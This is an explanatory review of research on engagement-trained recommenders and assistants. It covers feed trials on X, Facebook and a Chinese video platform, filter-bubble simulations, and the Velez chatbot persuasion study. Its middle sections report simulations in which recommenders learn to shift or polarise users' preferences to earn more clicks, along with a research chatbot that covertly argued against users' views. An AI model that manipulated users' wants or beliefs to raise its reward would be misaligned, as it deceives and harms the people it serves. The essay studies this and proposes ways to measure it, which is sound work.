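Replies may explain part of this. People tended to like and repost what matched their values, but they often replied to argue. Democrats' replies ran slightly against their stated values, and X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A system with that reward could learn to show people posts that annoy them. The evidence for this is thin, since replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, and Epstein and colleagues call for experiments to test it. An assistant rewarded for follow-up messages could make a similar error.

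### Whether people use social media more than they want to

An experiment on about 2,000 American adults in 2020 supports Kleinberg and colleagues' picture of a user whose impulses and intentions can conflict. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) offered people temporary incentives to spend less time on social media, and let them set limits on their own future screen time. Use stayed lower after the incentives ended, which suggests that social media is habit-forming. People also used the limits to cut their use substantially, which they would have had no reason to do if their impulses and intentions agreed.

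The team fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Allcott and colleagues still put the share at about a third in a June 2026 brief. According to Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real*, participants also reported that after cutting down, they were less likely to lose sleep or to use their phones to distract themselves from anxiety.

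The experiment also found that people pay little attention to how habits form and are partly unaware of their own lack of self-control. This makes the theory look optimistic, because Kleinberg's user stays away once a visit would leave her worse off. Someone who misjudges how long she will scroll may keep opening an app even when it leaves her worse off.

However, the study leaves a large gap in the case against the reward, because it changed people's incentives but not the ranking. It therefore cannot show how much of the problem the ranking causes. Overuse can occur without personalisation, as people watched too much television long before anyone personalised it. The estimate also implies that about two thirds of social media use does not come from self-control problems.

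### Trials that changed the feed

To test what ranking does to people, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to replace the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones for randomly chosen users during the 2020 US election. These users used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content. Surveys taken between two weeks and three months after the experiment began showed no detectable change in their polarization or political attitudes.

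A trial on X suggests that this result is less favorable to the platforms than it looks. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed, so the trial tested both turning the algorithm on for some people and turning it off for others.

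Turning the ranked feed off changed no political attitudes, just as on Facebook and Instagram. Turning it on raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. For example, 25% of those switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither change affected hostility between the parties, party loyalty or people's reported wellbeing.

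Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after the algorithm was switched off. If that is right, trials that switch off an algorithm after years of use will miss much of its effect. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the effects are small by conventional standards. They appeared within weeks, but the estimates come from the roughly 1,200 participants who had been using the chronological feed, and who may differ from the majority.

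It is harder to say that the reward was responsible, because the trial tested every difference between the two feeds at once. X's ranking promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news media, but a platform's owners can build such preferences into an algorithm even if it doesn't optimize for engagement.

A more targeted experiment kept X's ranking but moved one kind of post. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, recruited 1,256 users during the 2024 election campaign. After three days without changes, a browser extension rearranged their feeds for seven days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants, which cut exposure to them by 91%,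 and added more of them for others, which raised exposure by 23%. Three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale of 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term trend in American attitudes. Anger reported while scrolling changed by about 5 points out of 100 in each direction, and sadness by about 4. The effects on mood had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

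Engagement did not measurably change in either group, which counts against the second view. If showing hostile posts increases the reward, removing them should have reduced engagement on X. The researchers also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Perhaps ranking by engagement promotes political posts in general, including hostile ones. But the trial was too small to show much about sharing. The repost rate was 1.07% with extra hostile posts and 0.52% in the comparison group, a doubling that could be due to chance.

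| Trial | Time or engagement | Hostility between parties | Mood or wellbeing | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues: ranking off (Facebook, Instagram) | Fell | No detectable change | – | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues: ranking on (X) | Rose by 0.14 SD | No significant change | No significant change | Moved right by 0.12 SD |
| Gauthier and colleagues: ranking off (X) | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
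| Piccardi and colleagues: hostile posts moved down (X) | No significant change | 2.1 degrees warmer | Less anger and sadness while scrolling, no lasting change | – |

A dash marks an outcome outside the trial's main results.

### A campaign for sleep that kept people awake

These trials test ranking by engagement, and none of them isolates exploration. A ranked feed combines a reward, a prediction model, a pool of posts and some exploration, and switching to a chronological feed removes all of these together. Such a trial can show that ranking does harm, but not whether more exploration would have increased or reduced it.

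An experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms comes closer, though it had a different purpose. In spring 2022, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For a random tenth of its users, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for about a week. Each user received at most one boosted video, in a feed of roughly 400 videos a day.

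*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) followed 200,000 of the users, half of them from the group with the boost. During the campaign, that group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks, then returned to normal. For comparison, Luo and colleagues put the fall in use from leaving Facebook or getting a chronological feed at around 20% to 50%, but those are far more drastic changes.

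They explain the result as "forced exploration". The recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn whether they liked it. The campaign made it show them more, they watched, and the system updated its estimate of their interests. Afterwards it recommended more games, sport and anime, which people who like celebrity videos also tend to watch. Viewing of live streams, which a separate system handles, did not change, which is evidence against the idea that the celebrities simply made people like the app more.

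The rise in use is more convincing than the explanation. Only 18% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the reminders alone caused the effect, one clip of under 30 seconds nearly doubled late-night use among the people who saw it because of the campaign. In the following weeks, the share of celebrity videos in people's feeds was only 0.6% higher, while the share of games was 3.9% higher. Luo and colleagues also predicted that users with a moderate amount of celebrity content in their feeds would respond most. The results are in that direction, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

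If the explanation is right, the result supports both of the first two views. Exploration found an interest that the system had missed and made people more likely to watch its recommendations, as defenders of exploration promise. But because the system was rewarded for use, it turned that knowledge into more viewing in the middle of the night, which defeated the purpose of the campaign. The researchers did not measure sleep or wellbeing, so they cannot say whether the viewers were worse off, though extra viewing between 1 and 5 a.m. is less likely than most viewing to be time well spent.

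The maker of an AI assistant might add a feature for users' wellbeing, such as a suggestion to take a break. If the model learns from what people do next, a friendly suggestion that keeps the conversation going would earn more reward than one that ends it.

### When people use what they value

Defenders of engagement reply that people mostly spend time on things they like, and that recommenders help them find those things. The best recent figures come from Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, all of whom had worked for Netflix. They fitted a model of viewing choices to two million American users and about 7,000 titles, then estimated what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender:

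| Replacement | Estimated change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Random recommendations | −16% |
| The most popular titles for everybody | −12% |
| The kind of personalised algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier | −4% |

Switching to the popular titles or the older algorithm would also have made viewing much less varied. Netflix did not test these replacements on real users, but the team checked the model against an experiment that randomly changed how prominent different categories were. The model's predictions of how people would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did.

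The team also asked why users who are recommended a title are so much more likely to watch it than the average user who isn't. About half of the difference (51%) arises because Netflix recommends titles to people already inclined to watch them. Only 7% comes from the effect a recommendation would have on anybody. The remaining 42% comes from targeting, meaning that a recommendation has a larger effect on the people Netflix chooses to show it to. The biggest gains went to titles that appeal strongly to a particular group, such as a mid-sized audience that might otherwise have overlooked them.

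The extra viewing at Netflix, like the rise in use at Google, could come from interest or from impulse, and Netflix's figures don't distinguish between the two. Zielnicki and colleagues regard engagement and variety as good signs of long-term satisfaction because both are associated with customers staying subscribed, but they decline to put a precise value on the benefit to users.

Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, cite a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues estimated how much shoppers themselves gained from personalised rankings. The rankings benefited shoppers substantially compared with showing everybody the same bestsellers, though some shoppers gained much more than others. A purchase costs money and usually takes a moment's thought, so it is probably better evidence of what somebody wants than another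 minute of scrolling.

By the same reasoning, a renewed subscription is better evidence of value than a long session, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model a user's reflective side decides whether to come back at all. Habit weakens this evidence, since people can keep paying for something they would not sign up for today.

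## The case that a system learning from people will change them

If using a service creates a habit of using it, then the service partly shapes what people want. This is the central problem in the third view of recommenders. The first two views mostly leave it out. Defenders of exploration treat a person's interests as something to discover, and the model by Kleinberg and colleagues holds them fixed.

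Arguments about "filter bubbles" and "echo chambers" often run together three different claims:

- *The data narrow.* The system sees reactions only to what it shows, so it learns little about everything else.
- *The exposure narrows.* The user sees a smaller range of things.
- *The wants change.* The user comes to like or believe things that she otherwise would not have.

The remedy depends on whether only the feed has narrowed or the person's interests have too. Someone whose feed has shrunk to cookery videos may still love history, and would open a history video if one appeared. In that case, more exploration by the recommender would fix her feed. If months of cookery videos have dulled her interest in history, offering it again may not be enough.

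### Fixed tastes, shrinking choices

Luo and colleagues say a recommender is in an "inaction zone" when routine feedback holds too little information to justify a change of policy. The sleep campaign they studied may have pushed a real recommender out of such a zone, which makes it some of the closest evidence from a live system that the data a recommender learns from become narrower.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates a system that keeps retraining on data it helped to produce. The 100 simulated users have fixed tastes, which they judge almost perfectly. In each round, ten new items arrive and each user picks one item based on its appeal and its place in the list. Under the simulation's formula, an item in tenth place has to appeal to a user about six times as much as the top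 item to be picked over it.

The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal system that knew everybody's tastes. To measure how alike users' choices were, they paired each user with the person the system considered most similar, then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. When a recommender trained only once, the pairs became slightly more alike, but the effect soon faded. When it retrained every round, they became more alike than under the ideal system, and the gap kept growing with no matching gain in how much users liked what they chose. Random recommendations did not have this effect. The users who benefited least from the recommendations tended to be those whose choices became most like those of the person they were paired with.

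Users' tastes were fixed in the simulation, so it shows that a feed can narrow without changing what anyone wants. Chaney and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of a simple partial remedy, weighting the data to correct for what the system had shown, much as an engineer divides clicks by the probability of showing an item. This could make users' choices both less alike and more satisfying.

### Five rounds of a loop

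Jiang and colleagues model users whose tastes change. They use "filter bubble" only for a narrowing of what a user is shown, and "echo chamber" for an interest that repeated exposure strengthens or weakens. In their simulation, a user has a level of interest μ in each item, and her chance of clicking it is 1/(1 + e^−μ), so zero interest means a 50% chance. A click moves μ by a small step. If she is shown the item and doesn't click, μ moves by the same amount in the other direction.

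Suppose a user is equally interested in cookery and history, with μ at 0.4 for both, which gives a 60% chance of a click. A service shows her ten videos a round. Each click raises μ for that topic by 0.1 and each refusal lowers it by 0.1, a much larger step than in the original simulation, so that the effect appears quickly. If all ten videos are about cookery, she clicks about six and ignores four. Her μ for cookery rises by 0.2, and her chance of clicking the next cookery video becomes 65%. The table compares a system that happens to start with cookery and never tries anything else with one that shows five videos on each topic:

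| Round | Cookery only: chance of clicking cookery | Cookery only: chance of clicking history, if shown | Even mix: chance of clicking either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 65% | 60% | 62% |
| 3 | 71% | 60% | 65% |
| 4 | 79% | 60% | 68% |
| 5 | 87% | 60% | 72% |

The cookery-only feed shows all three kinds of narrowing or change. After five rounds, the system has 50 observations about cookery and none about history. The user has seen only cookery, and she now clearly prefers it, although she began with no preference. Her click rate has risen from 60% to 87%, which the people who run the service could easily take as proof that the system had learned her tastes.

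The even mix keeps her two interests equal and gives the system data on both. It slows the loop but does not stop it, because her interest in both topics still grows. It also gets fewer clicks, about 33 from the 50 videos compared with about 36 from cookery alone.

### Exploration as the remedy

Jiang and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a user's interest in an item drifts without limit if a system keeps showing it forever. A recommender can therefore control only the speed of the drift, unless it stops showing the item. They simulated several algorithms that each showed one user five of 100 items at a time. Random recommendation changed the user's interests most slowly. Thompson sampling and an upper confidence bound method changed them faster, and both soon narrowed to a handful of items. Both methods explore less as their estimates become more certain, and by then the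 recommendations and the user's interests are already reinforcing each other.

A little exploration can even speed up the change in a user's interests. A system with perfect knowledge of her current interests will keep showing her initial favourites. When the researchers added a small amount of noise to the system's rankings, it showed her items whose appeal grew faster, and her interests changed more quickly. The change slowed down only with larger amounts of noise. This resembles the sleep campaign, where a brief experiment seems to have found an interest that the recommender then reinforced.

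The best remedy in the simulation was to combine continued random exploration with a growing pool of items. A system that runs forever with a fixed pool must show at least one item endlessly, but if the pool grows in proportion to time, the system can limit how often it shows each item. The upper confidence bound method, which must show every new item first, stopped the runaway change even when the pool grew more slowly than that. Thompson sampling needed the faster growth. Systems that used perfect information about the user to pick the top items never stopped the change, however fast the pool grew.

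An "item" in this model can also be a whole category, so adding many new cookery videos might not help someone whose interest attaches to cookery in general. An assistant can write endless new sentences but perhaps in only a few tones, so the same problem could arise if a user grows attached to one tone.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that interest reinforces itself. The studies of music suggest that real people get bored, which would slow the loop even if engineers did nothing. The field evidence that Jiang and colleagues cite is mixed. On the film site MovieLens, users were recommended and watched a narrower range of films over time. On Facebook, people's own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers.

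### Why a system that plans ahead would change its users

All of these loops can arise without training a system to change anybody. But the cookery-only feed earned its three extra clicks by making the user keener on cookery, and a system trained to maximise clicks over all five rounds would be rewarded for that. This is an influence incentive, a training pressure to change what users want or believe because changed users give more reward. Jiang and colleagues simulated a system of this kind, which ranked items by how fast they would change the user's interest instead of by how much she currently liked them. This maximised her long-run clicks and also changed her interests fastest.

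Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe the incentive with a causal diagram. A recommendation can lead to reward because it suits the user and she clicks it. It can also change her opinions in a way that makes later recommendations more successful. The total reward used to train the system counts both effects without distinguishing between them. They define tampering by imagining the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on opinions. If the resulting policy would ever recommend something different from the real system, the real system is tampering with its users.

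They then built a small simulation in which a recommender could get more clicks by tampering with its users. It makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes her more likely to click those from her own side, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers included this effect because some studies of social media had found that exposure to opposing views can polarise people.

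The recommender learned a three-phase strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed her articles from the other side, which she rarely clicked. In the second half it showed her own side's articles, which she now clicked more often. If seven right-wing articles were enough to raise a left-wing user's chance of clicking left-wing articles from 40% to the limit, the recommender would lose about two clicks by showing them and then gain about five over the last 15 recommendations.

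The system used the mirror image of this strategy on right-wing users, and it left centrists alone because nothing it showed them changed their opinions. It also applied the strategy to new users outside its training group. Researchers have since found language models that target susceptible users in a similar but less crude way.

However, a much simpler rule earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first ten articles, then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy when a safer one was nearly as good. It also suggests that, at least in this small simulation, a designer could rule out the manipulation and lose little reward. The simple rule probably did well partly because it polarised some users by chance.

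### Why looking one step ahead does not remove the problem

A contextual bandit has less incentive to change its users because it scores each choice separately. If a left-wing reader has a 10% chance of clicking one article and a 40% chance of clicking another, showing her the first counts as a loss. The bandit gets no credit for any effect the article has on what she clicks next week.

This protection is easy to lose. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested it with a simple game in which a learner plays against its past self. If the learner cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A learner trained only on the present round should therefore almost never cooperate, and the basic versions almost never did.

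The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a learner in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly varies their settings. Copies that happened to cooperate improved their own conditions, so they scored higher and the procedure duplicated them. With large populations, many learners ended up cooperating. Each learner optimized only for the current round, but the selection among them rewarded effects that took longer to appear.

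The same thing happened in a simulated news recommender, where seeing an article increases a user's interest in its topic and satisfied users visit more often. Selecting among models made predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users more quickly. The extra change appeared only in models that predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker models are not good enough to learn to increase their reward by changing users.

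One result in the study is a particular concern for bandits. Even without selection among copies, a one-step learner that chose at random 10% of the time cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. A learner that usually repeats its last action mostly sees the results of cooperating just after it has cooperated, so it credits the current choice with a reward that the previous one produced. A recommender that shows someone the same kind of thing day after day could make a similar error.

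Companies also use A/B tests to select among models. When Google compares versions of a recommender over six weeks and counts how often people return, a version that makes people more dependent on the service can score higher, even if its algorithm is optimized only for the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not study this kind of selection, but the logic of their experiment applies to it. In their experiments, they tried moving the learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from the changes it had made. This remedy largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the simulated recommender.

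### Putting a price on changing people

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose measuring a recommender's influence on users before launch. Engineers would use past logs to train a model of how users' preferences change, then use that model to simulate the new recommender's effect on them. They would compare the simulated preferences with a baseline they consider safe. The researchers suggest two such baselines, the user's initial preferences and the preferences she would have developed if she had received random recommendations.

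The system can then train on a broader objective:

score = value to the user as she is now + value to the user as she was at the start + value to the user as she would be after random recommendations

All three terms judge the same recommended items. A system that changes someone's tastes and then satisfies the new ones does well on the first term and badly on the other two. The team tested this on simulated users who gradually come to prefer what they expect to be offered, and who are easier to please if they have certain tastes:

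| Judged by | One-step system | Long-horizon system | Long-horizon system with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Preferences at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement, but its recommendations had no value when judged by users' original preferences. The one-step system pushed users in the same direction, but less far. The penalty kept preferences much closer to both baselines and reduced engagement by 30%, a large loss for a company that depends on engagement. The total more than doubled, but the penalised system was trained to increase it, so the increase shows that the training worked, not that users were better off.

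In practice, engineers would not know the true rules for how preferences change. When the team trained the penalised system on a model learned from past data, its true total was almost as high, at 15.52. But the learned model overestimated the total for the unpenalised system trained on it, giving 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. A check before launch using the learned model would have ranked the two systems correctly but understated the gap between them by about a third.

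The choice of baseline is harder to defend. Tastes do not naturally develop from a stream of random items, and in Jiang and colleagues' model even random recommendations change people. The penalty would also apply to a recommender that helped somebody discover opera. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe changes is incomplete and will penalise some harmless systems. They also say they designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on the incentive, which it may not do in real settings.

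### What has happened to real people

Every result so far about influence incentives comes from a simulation in which researchers chose how people's preferences would change. The simulations show what training can produce if people respond in those ways. Field studies are needed to find out whether people do respond that way, and how strongly.

Even narrowing is less universal than the theory suggests. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) reports research finding that someone who followed YouTube's recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than users typically do. In this case, people's own choices seem to explain the extreme viewing more than the algorithm does.

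The largest direct test of filter bubbles is Liu, Hu and colleagues' *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). Allison Chaney and Brandon Stewart, who worked on the study, had also written the simulation of users who become more alike. The team built a copy of YouTube's interface and controlled which videos it recommended, so that some people got more partisan suggestions than others. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they found that creating filter bubbles and "rabbit holes" this way had limited effects on political attitudes.

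This is good evidence that narrowing what people see does not quickly change what they think. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The simulated loops run for many rounds, and people worry about what real services do over months or years. In Gauthier and colleagues' seven-week trial on X, the ranked feed did change some political opinions.

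The best evidence on chat assistants comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs. Another group used an ordinary version and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

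| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change was too small to distinguish from zero, partly because the chatbot rarely had an opening to argue. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to covert argument never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But even among people who received the argument because of their assignment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 SD. A passing mention seems to persuade far less than a sustained discussion.

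People also noticed the influence. Those who got the covert arguments rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. If a company's reward included return visits, this sort of influence might therefore reduce it. This counts against the third view, which tends to assume that changing users increases the reward.

A smaller experiment within the study, run before the main trial, is less reassuring. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly set up to speak favourably of it to half of them. Attitudes moved by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD of the difference remained three weeks later. Covert influence can work when people are already talking about the subject, as they often are with an assistant that helps them think through a career or a marriage.

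The study also did not test a system with an incentive to influence people. Velez and colleagues wrote the chatbot's instructions themselves and told it to be restrained. It did not learn which arguments worked on which person, and it was not trained with rewards for persuading people. The result shows that one cautious method of covert persuasion has little effect, but not what methods a system might find after millions of trials.

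The evidence doesn't clearly support a simple echo chamber in conversation either. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which researchers instructed chatbots to either strengthen or weaken people's political views. Conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and the researchers found no sign that a chatbot could strengthen those beliefs. But political opinions may be a poor guide to how other wants change. The experiment on digital addiction found that using social media is itself habit-forming, which is better field evidence of changed wants than any of the political studies provide.

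### A study that could settle it

A decisive study would randomly assign people to different systems for many months. One group would use a system trained on long-term engagement, another a one-step learner, and a third a system that did not learn from its users. Everyone would then get the same varied selection for a few weeks. If the groups still chose differently, the systems had changed what people wanted, and if they didn't, only their exposure had differed. Clicks from the earlier months couldn't distinguish these cases, because the groups would have been choosing from different options.

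The study would have to be large as well as long. With measurements as precise as those of Velez and colleagues, it would need roughly 5,000 people for each comparison between two groups to reliably detect an effect as small as 0.034 SD. It should also measure what people want outside the service, for instance by asking how they hope to spend their time and what they have given up. The researchers should ask about participants' hopes at the start as well as at the end, because people whose wants have changed will judge the change by their new wants. They should also ask participants whose system never learned from them what they think of the changes in the other participants.

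## Who pays for exploration, and whether they agreed to it

Such a study would need thousands of volunteers. Recommenders already experiment on far more people than that and rarely ask for their consent. Defenders of exploration see little wrong with this, because each user puts up with an occasional dull suggestion and in return gets a service that has learned from the suggestions shown to everyone else. That defence works only if the burden is small and shared fairly evenly.

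### How much exploration people tolerate

The main evidence on how much exploration harms users comes from *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, a 2018 study of more than 600 people. Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn* describes the set-up. Participants looked for a film to watch on a made-up streaming service, and a panel recommended five films based on their shortlist so far. The researchers filled between zero and five of the slots with randomly chosen films to find out the worst that exploration could do.

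Participants found the panel significantly less relevant, helpful and transparent only when it included more than two random films, and the change was fairly sharp. Clicks followed the same pattern, so heavy exploration partly defeats its own purpose because people stop reacting and the system learns less.

This is reassuring for recommenders, most of which explore far less than two slots in five, but less so for assistants. Participants could ignore a random film because there were better ones next to it. An assistant usually gives one reply at a time, so when it experiments with that reply, the person has no other to choose instead.

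An average can also hide users who tolerate much less exploration. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* defines saturation as the point at which more exploration stops making recommendations more useful for a particular user. It used old logs from MovieLens and the music service Last.fm, and measured usefulness mainly by whether the recommendations included the item the person chose next. People with short histories reached saturation earlier. If that is right, new users stop benefiting from exploration sooner, even though the system knows least about them and so has the most reason to experiment on them.

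The evidence for it is weak, however. None of these people received the recommendations, and the researchers did not deliberately vary how much the systems explored. They also set each user's saturation point at the first increase in variety that brought no improvement. Users with short histories have few choices to average at each level of variety, so chance alone will often put their saturation point early.

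A platform can reduce the losses from exploration by choosing where to explore. *Where to Explore* (Chen and Hegde, 2025) describes a test on a television streaming service with over 100 million monthly users. One group got a row called "Something Completely Different", which showed random titles from a vetted pool. The row sat low on the home page, in a position that only about 10% of sessions reached and that produced about 1% of viewing. Another group got random titles mixed into the main "Recommended for You" row, enough to put a similar share of viewing at risk.

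Compared with no exploration, engagement was 0.28% higher with the separate row and 0.13% lower with the mixed one. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the test is only weak evidence that the separate row is better. "Cost" here also means viewing lost by the platform. Putting the row low on the page means the experiment reaches people who have scrolled past everything above it. They may want something new, or they may be the people the recommender already serves worst.

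### How one group can make another worse off

Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, show that a group's results can get worse because another group uses the same system. Their example is a navigation service that has to learn which of two bridges is quicker. Out of 10,000 travellers:

- 9,500 belong to the majority and can reach only the top bridge.
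- 475 belong to the minority and can reach only the bottom bridge.
- 25 belong to the minority and can reach both.

The service has a real choice only for the last 25. Suppose that 50% of trips over the top bridge arrive on time, against 48% over the bottom one, and that the service's estimates are accurate. It uses an upper confidence bound rule with a bonus of 1/√n after n trips over a bridge:

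| Who uses the service | Top bridge: trips and score | Bottom bridge: trips and score | Route for the 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 9,500 trips: 0.50 + 0.01 = 0.51 | 500 trips: 0.48 + 0.045 = 0.525 | Bottom (worse) |
| Minority only | 25 trips: 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70 | 475 trips: 0.48 + 0.046 = 0.526 | Top (better) |

The majority supplies so much data about the top bridge that the service favors exploring the bottom one, and the 25 are the only people for whom it can choose that bridge. Without the majority, those 25 people would have got the better route. If the bottom bridge were better, the majority's presence would help them instead. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always secure the better of the two outcomes, because it cannot distinguish the two situations when the bridges are nearly equal.

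The harm in this example is small and temporary. After about 30,000 travellers, the bonus for the bottom bridge has shrunk enough for the service to switch to the top one. By then about 75 people have taken the worse route, causing one or two extra late arrivals in total. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, call the example "somewhat pathological" for this reason, and argue that over a long enough period no group loses from another's presence. But a news page that changes its stories every hour may never keep the same ones long enough for this to apply.

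Raghavan and colleagues also find that the problem goes away if the features of people and options vary enough. A system that always picks the option it currently estimates to be best will then explore anyway, because that option differs between visitors. It gathers evidence about many options without ever giving anybody one it estimates to be worse. In their model, small random differences in every feature are enough for this greedy system to do nearly as well as any other, and the harm from the majority essentially disappears.

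The proof assumes that one formula predicts everyone's reactions, so that evidence about one option carries over to others. That assumption doesn't hold for the bridges, because people learn nothing about one by crossing the other. A recommender with millions of varied users may need less deliberate exploration than the worst case suggests, but somebody still has to be first to try a video unlike any other. An assistant that learns about a single person can rely only on variety in that person's requests, not on differences between people.

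### Dividing the cost

Even in the long run, when every group gains or at least is no worse off, one group can end up doing all the testing, as Baek and Farias show. To illustrate their argument with invented numbers, suppose doctors have a new treatment that they could give to either of two groups of patients. Group A's usual treatment works for 60% of patients and group B's for 80%. The new one works for only 50% in both groups, but the doctors don't know that yet. Each trial therefore lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points for a patient in group A and by 30 for a patient in group B.

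A wide gap shows up faster than a narrow one. Say that group A alone would need 900 trials to rule out the new treatment and group B alone would need 100. If they pool their results, 900 trials between them are enough for both. The costs in the table are the successful treatments that each group can expect to lose:

| Arrangement | Trials on A | Trials on B | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
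| Each group learns alone | 900 | 100 | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Lowest total cost | 900 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Equal numbers of trials | 450 | 450 | 45 | 135 | 180 |
| Nash bargaining | 850 | 50 | 85 | 15 | 100 |

An algorithm that minimises total regret will run every trial on group A, because its patients have the worse alternative and so lose less when an experiment fails. Group A then gains nothing from sharing data, while group B learns from the trials without taking part in any. Splitting the trials equally doesn't solve this, because group B would then lose more than four times as much as it would on its own.

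*Nash bargaining*, which John Nash proposed in 1950, measures each group's gain over what it would have got alone and chooses the arrangement with the largest product of gains. Here, the chosen arrangement gives group A a gain of 5 and group B a gain of 15, for a product of 75. The arrangement with the lowest total burden has a product of zero because group A gains nothing. The fairer division raises the total burden from 90 to 100.

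Baek and Farias prove that, under broad conditions, every policy with the lowest long-run regret, including a standard upper confidence bound method, is unfair in this way. They also tested their alternative on real data about warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between patients. When they grouped the patients by race and age, they could balance the groups' gains with a small increase in total regret.

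The method requires someone to decide which groups count, and it takes their starting positions as given, so group A still bears most of the burden in the example. Neither theory shows how unevenly a real feed spreads its experiments across users, which would require knowing how much each user's feed explores.

### How much a live feed explores

Outsiders have to use the feed itself to estimate how much a recommender explores. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) examined the first thousand videos in the viewing histories of 220 users, who had obtained their data from TikTok under European data law and donated it. The researchers counted a video as exploiting a known interest if it matched the user's earlier behavior, for instance by sharing a hashtag with a recent video the user had liked or watched to the end. A little over half of the videos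 matched, but about 20% matched by chance in shuffled histories, so the researchers estimated the true share at 30% to 50%.

The share of videos that TikTok showed as exploration could be much lower than 50% to 70%, because that range includes every video whose selection the researchers could not explain. TikTok may have chosen some of those videos because similar people had enjoyed them.

The differences between users matter more for who bears the burden of exploration. In the quarter of users with the most matches, 74% of videos matched, compared with 31% in the quarter with the fewest. The first group also liked 14% of their videos, and the second only 3%. Perhaps people who give TikTok few signals get more of its experiments. But the method would produce some of this difference anyway, since someone who never likes a video can't have a match based on likes.

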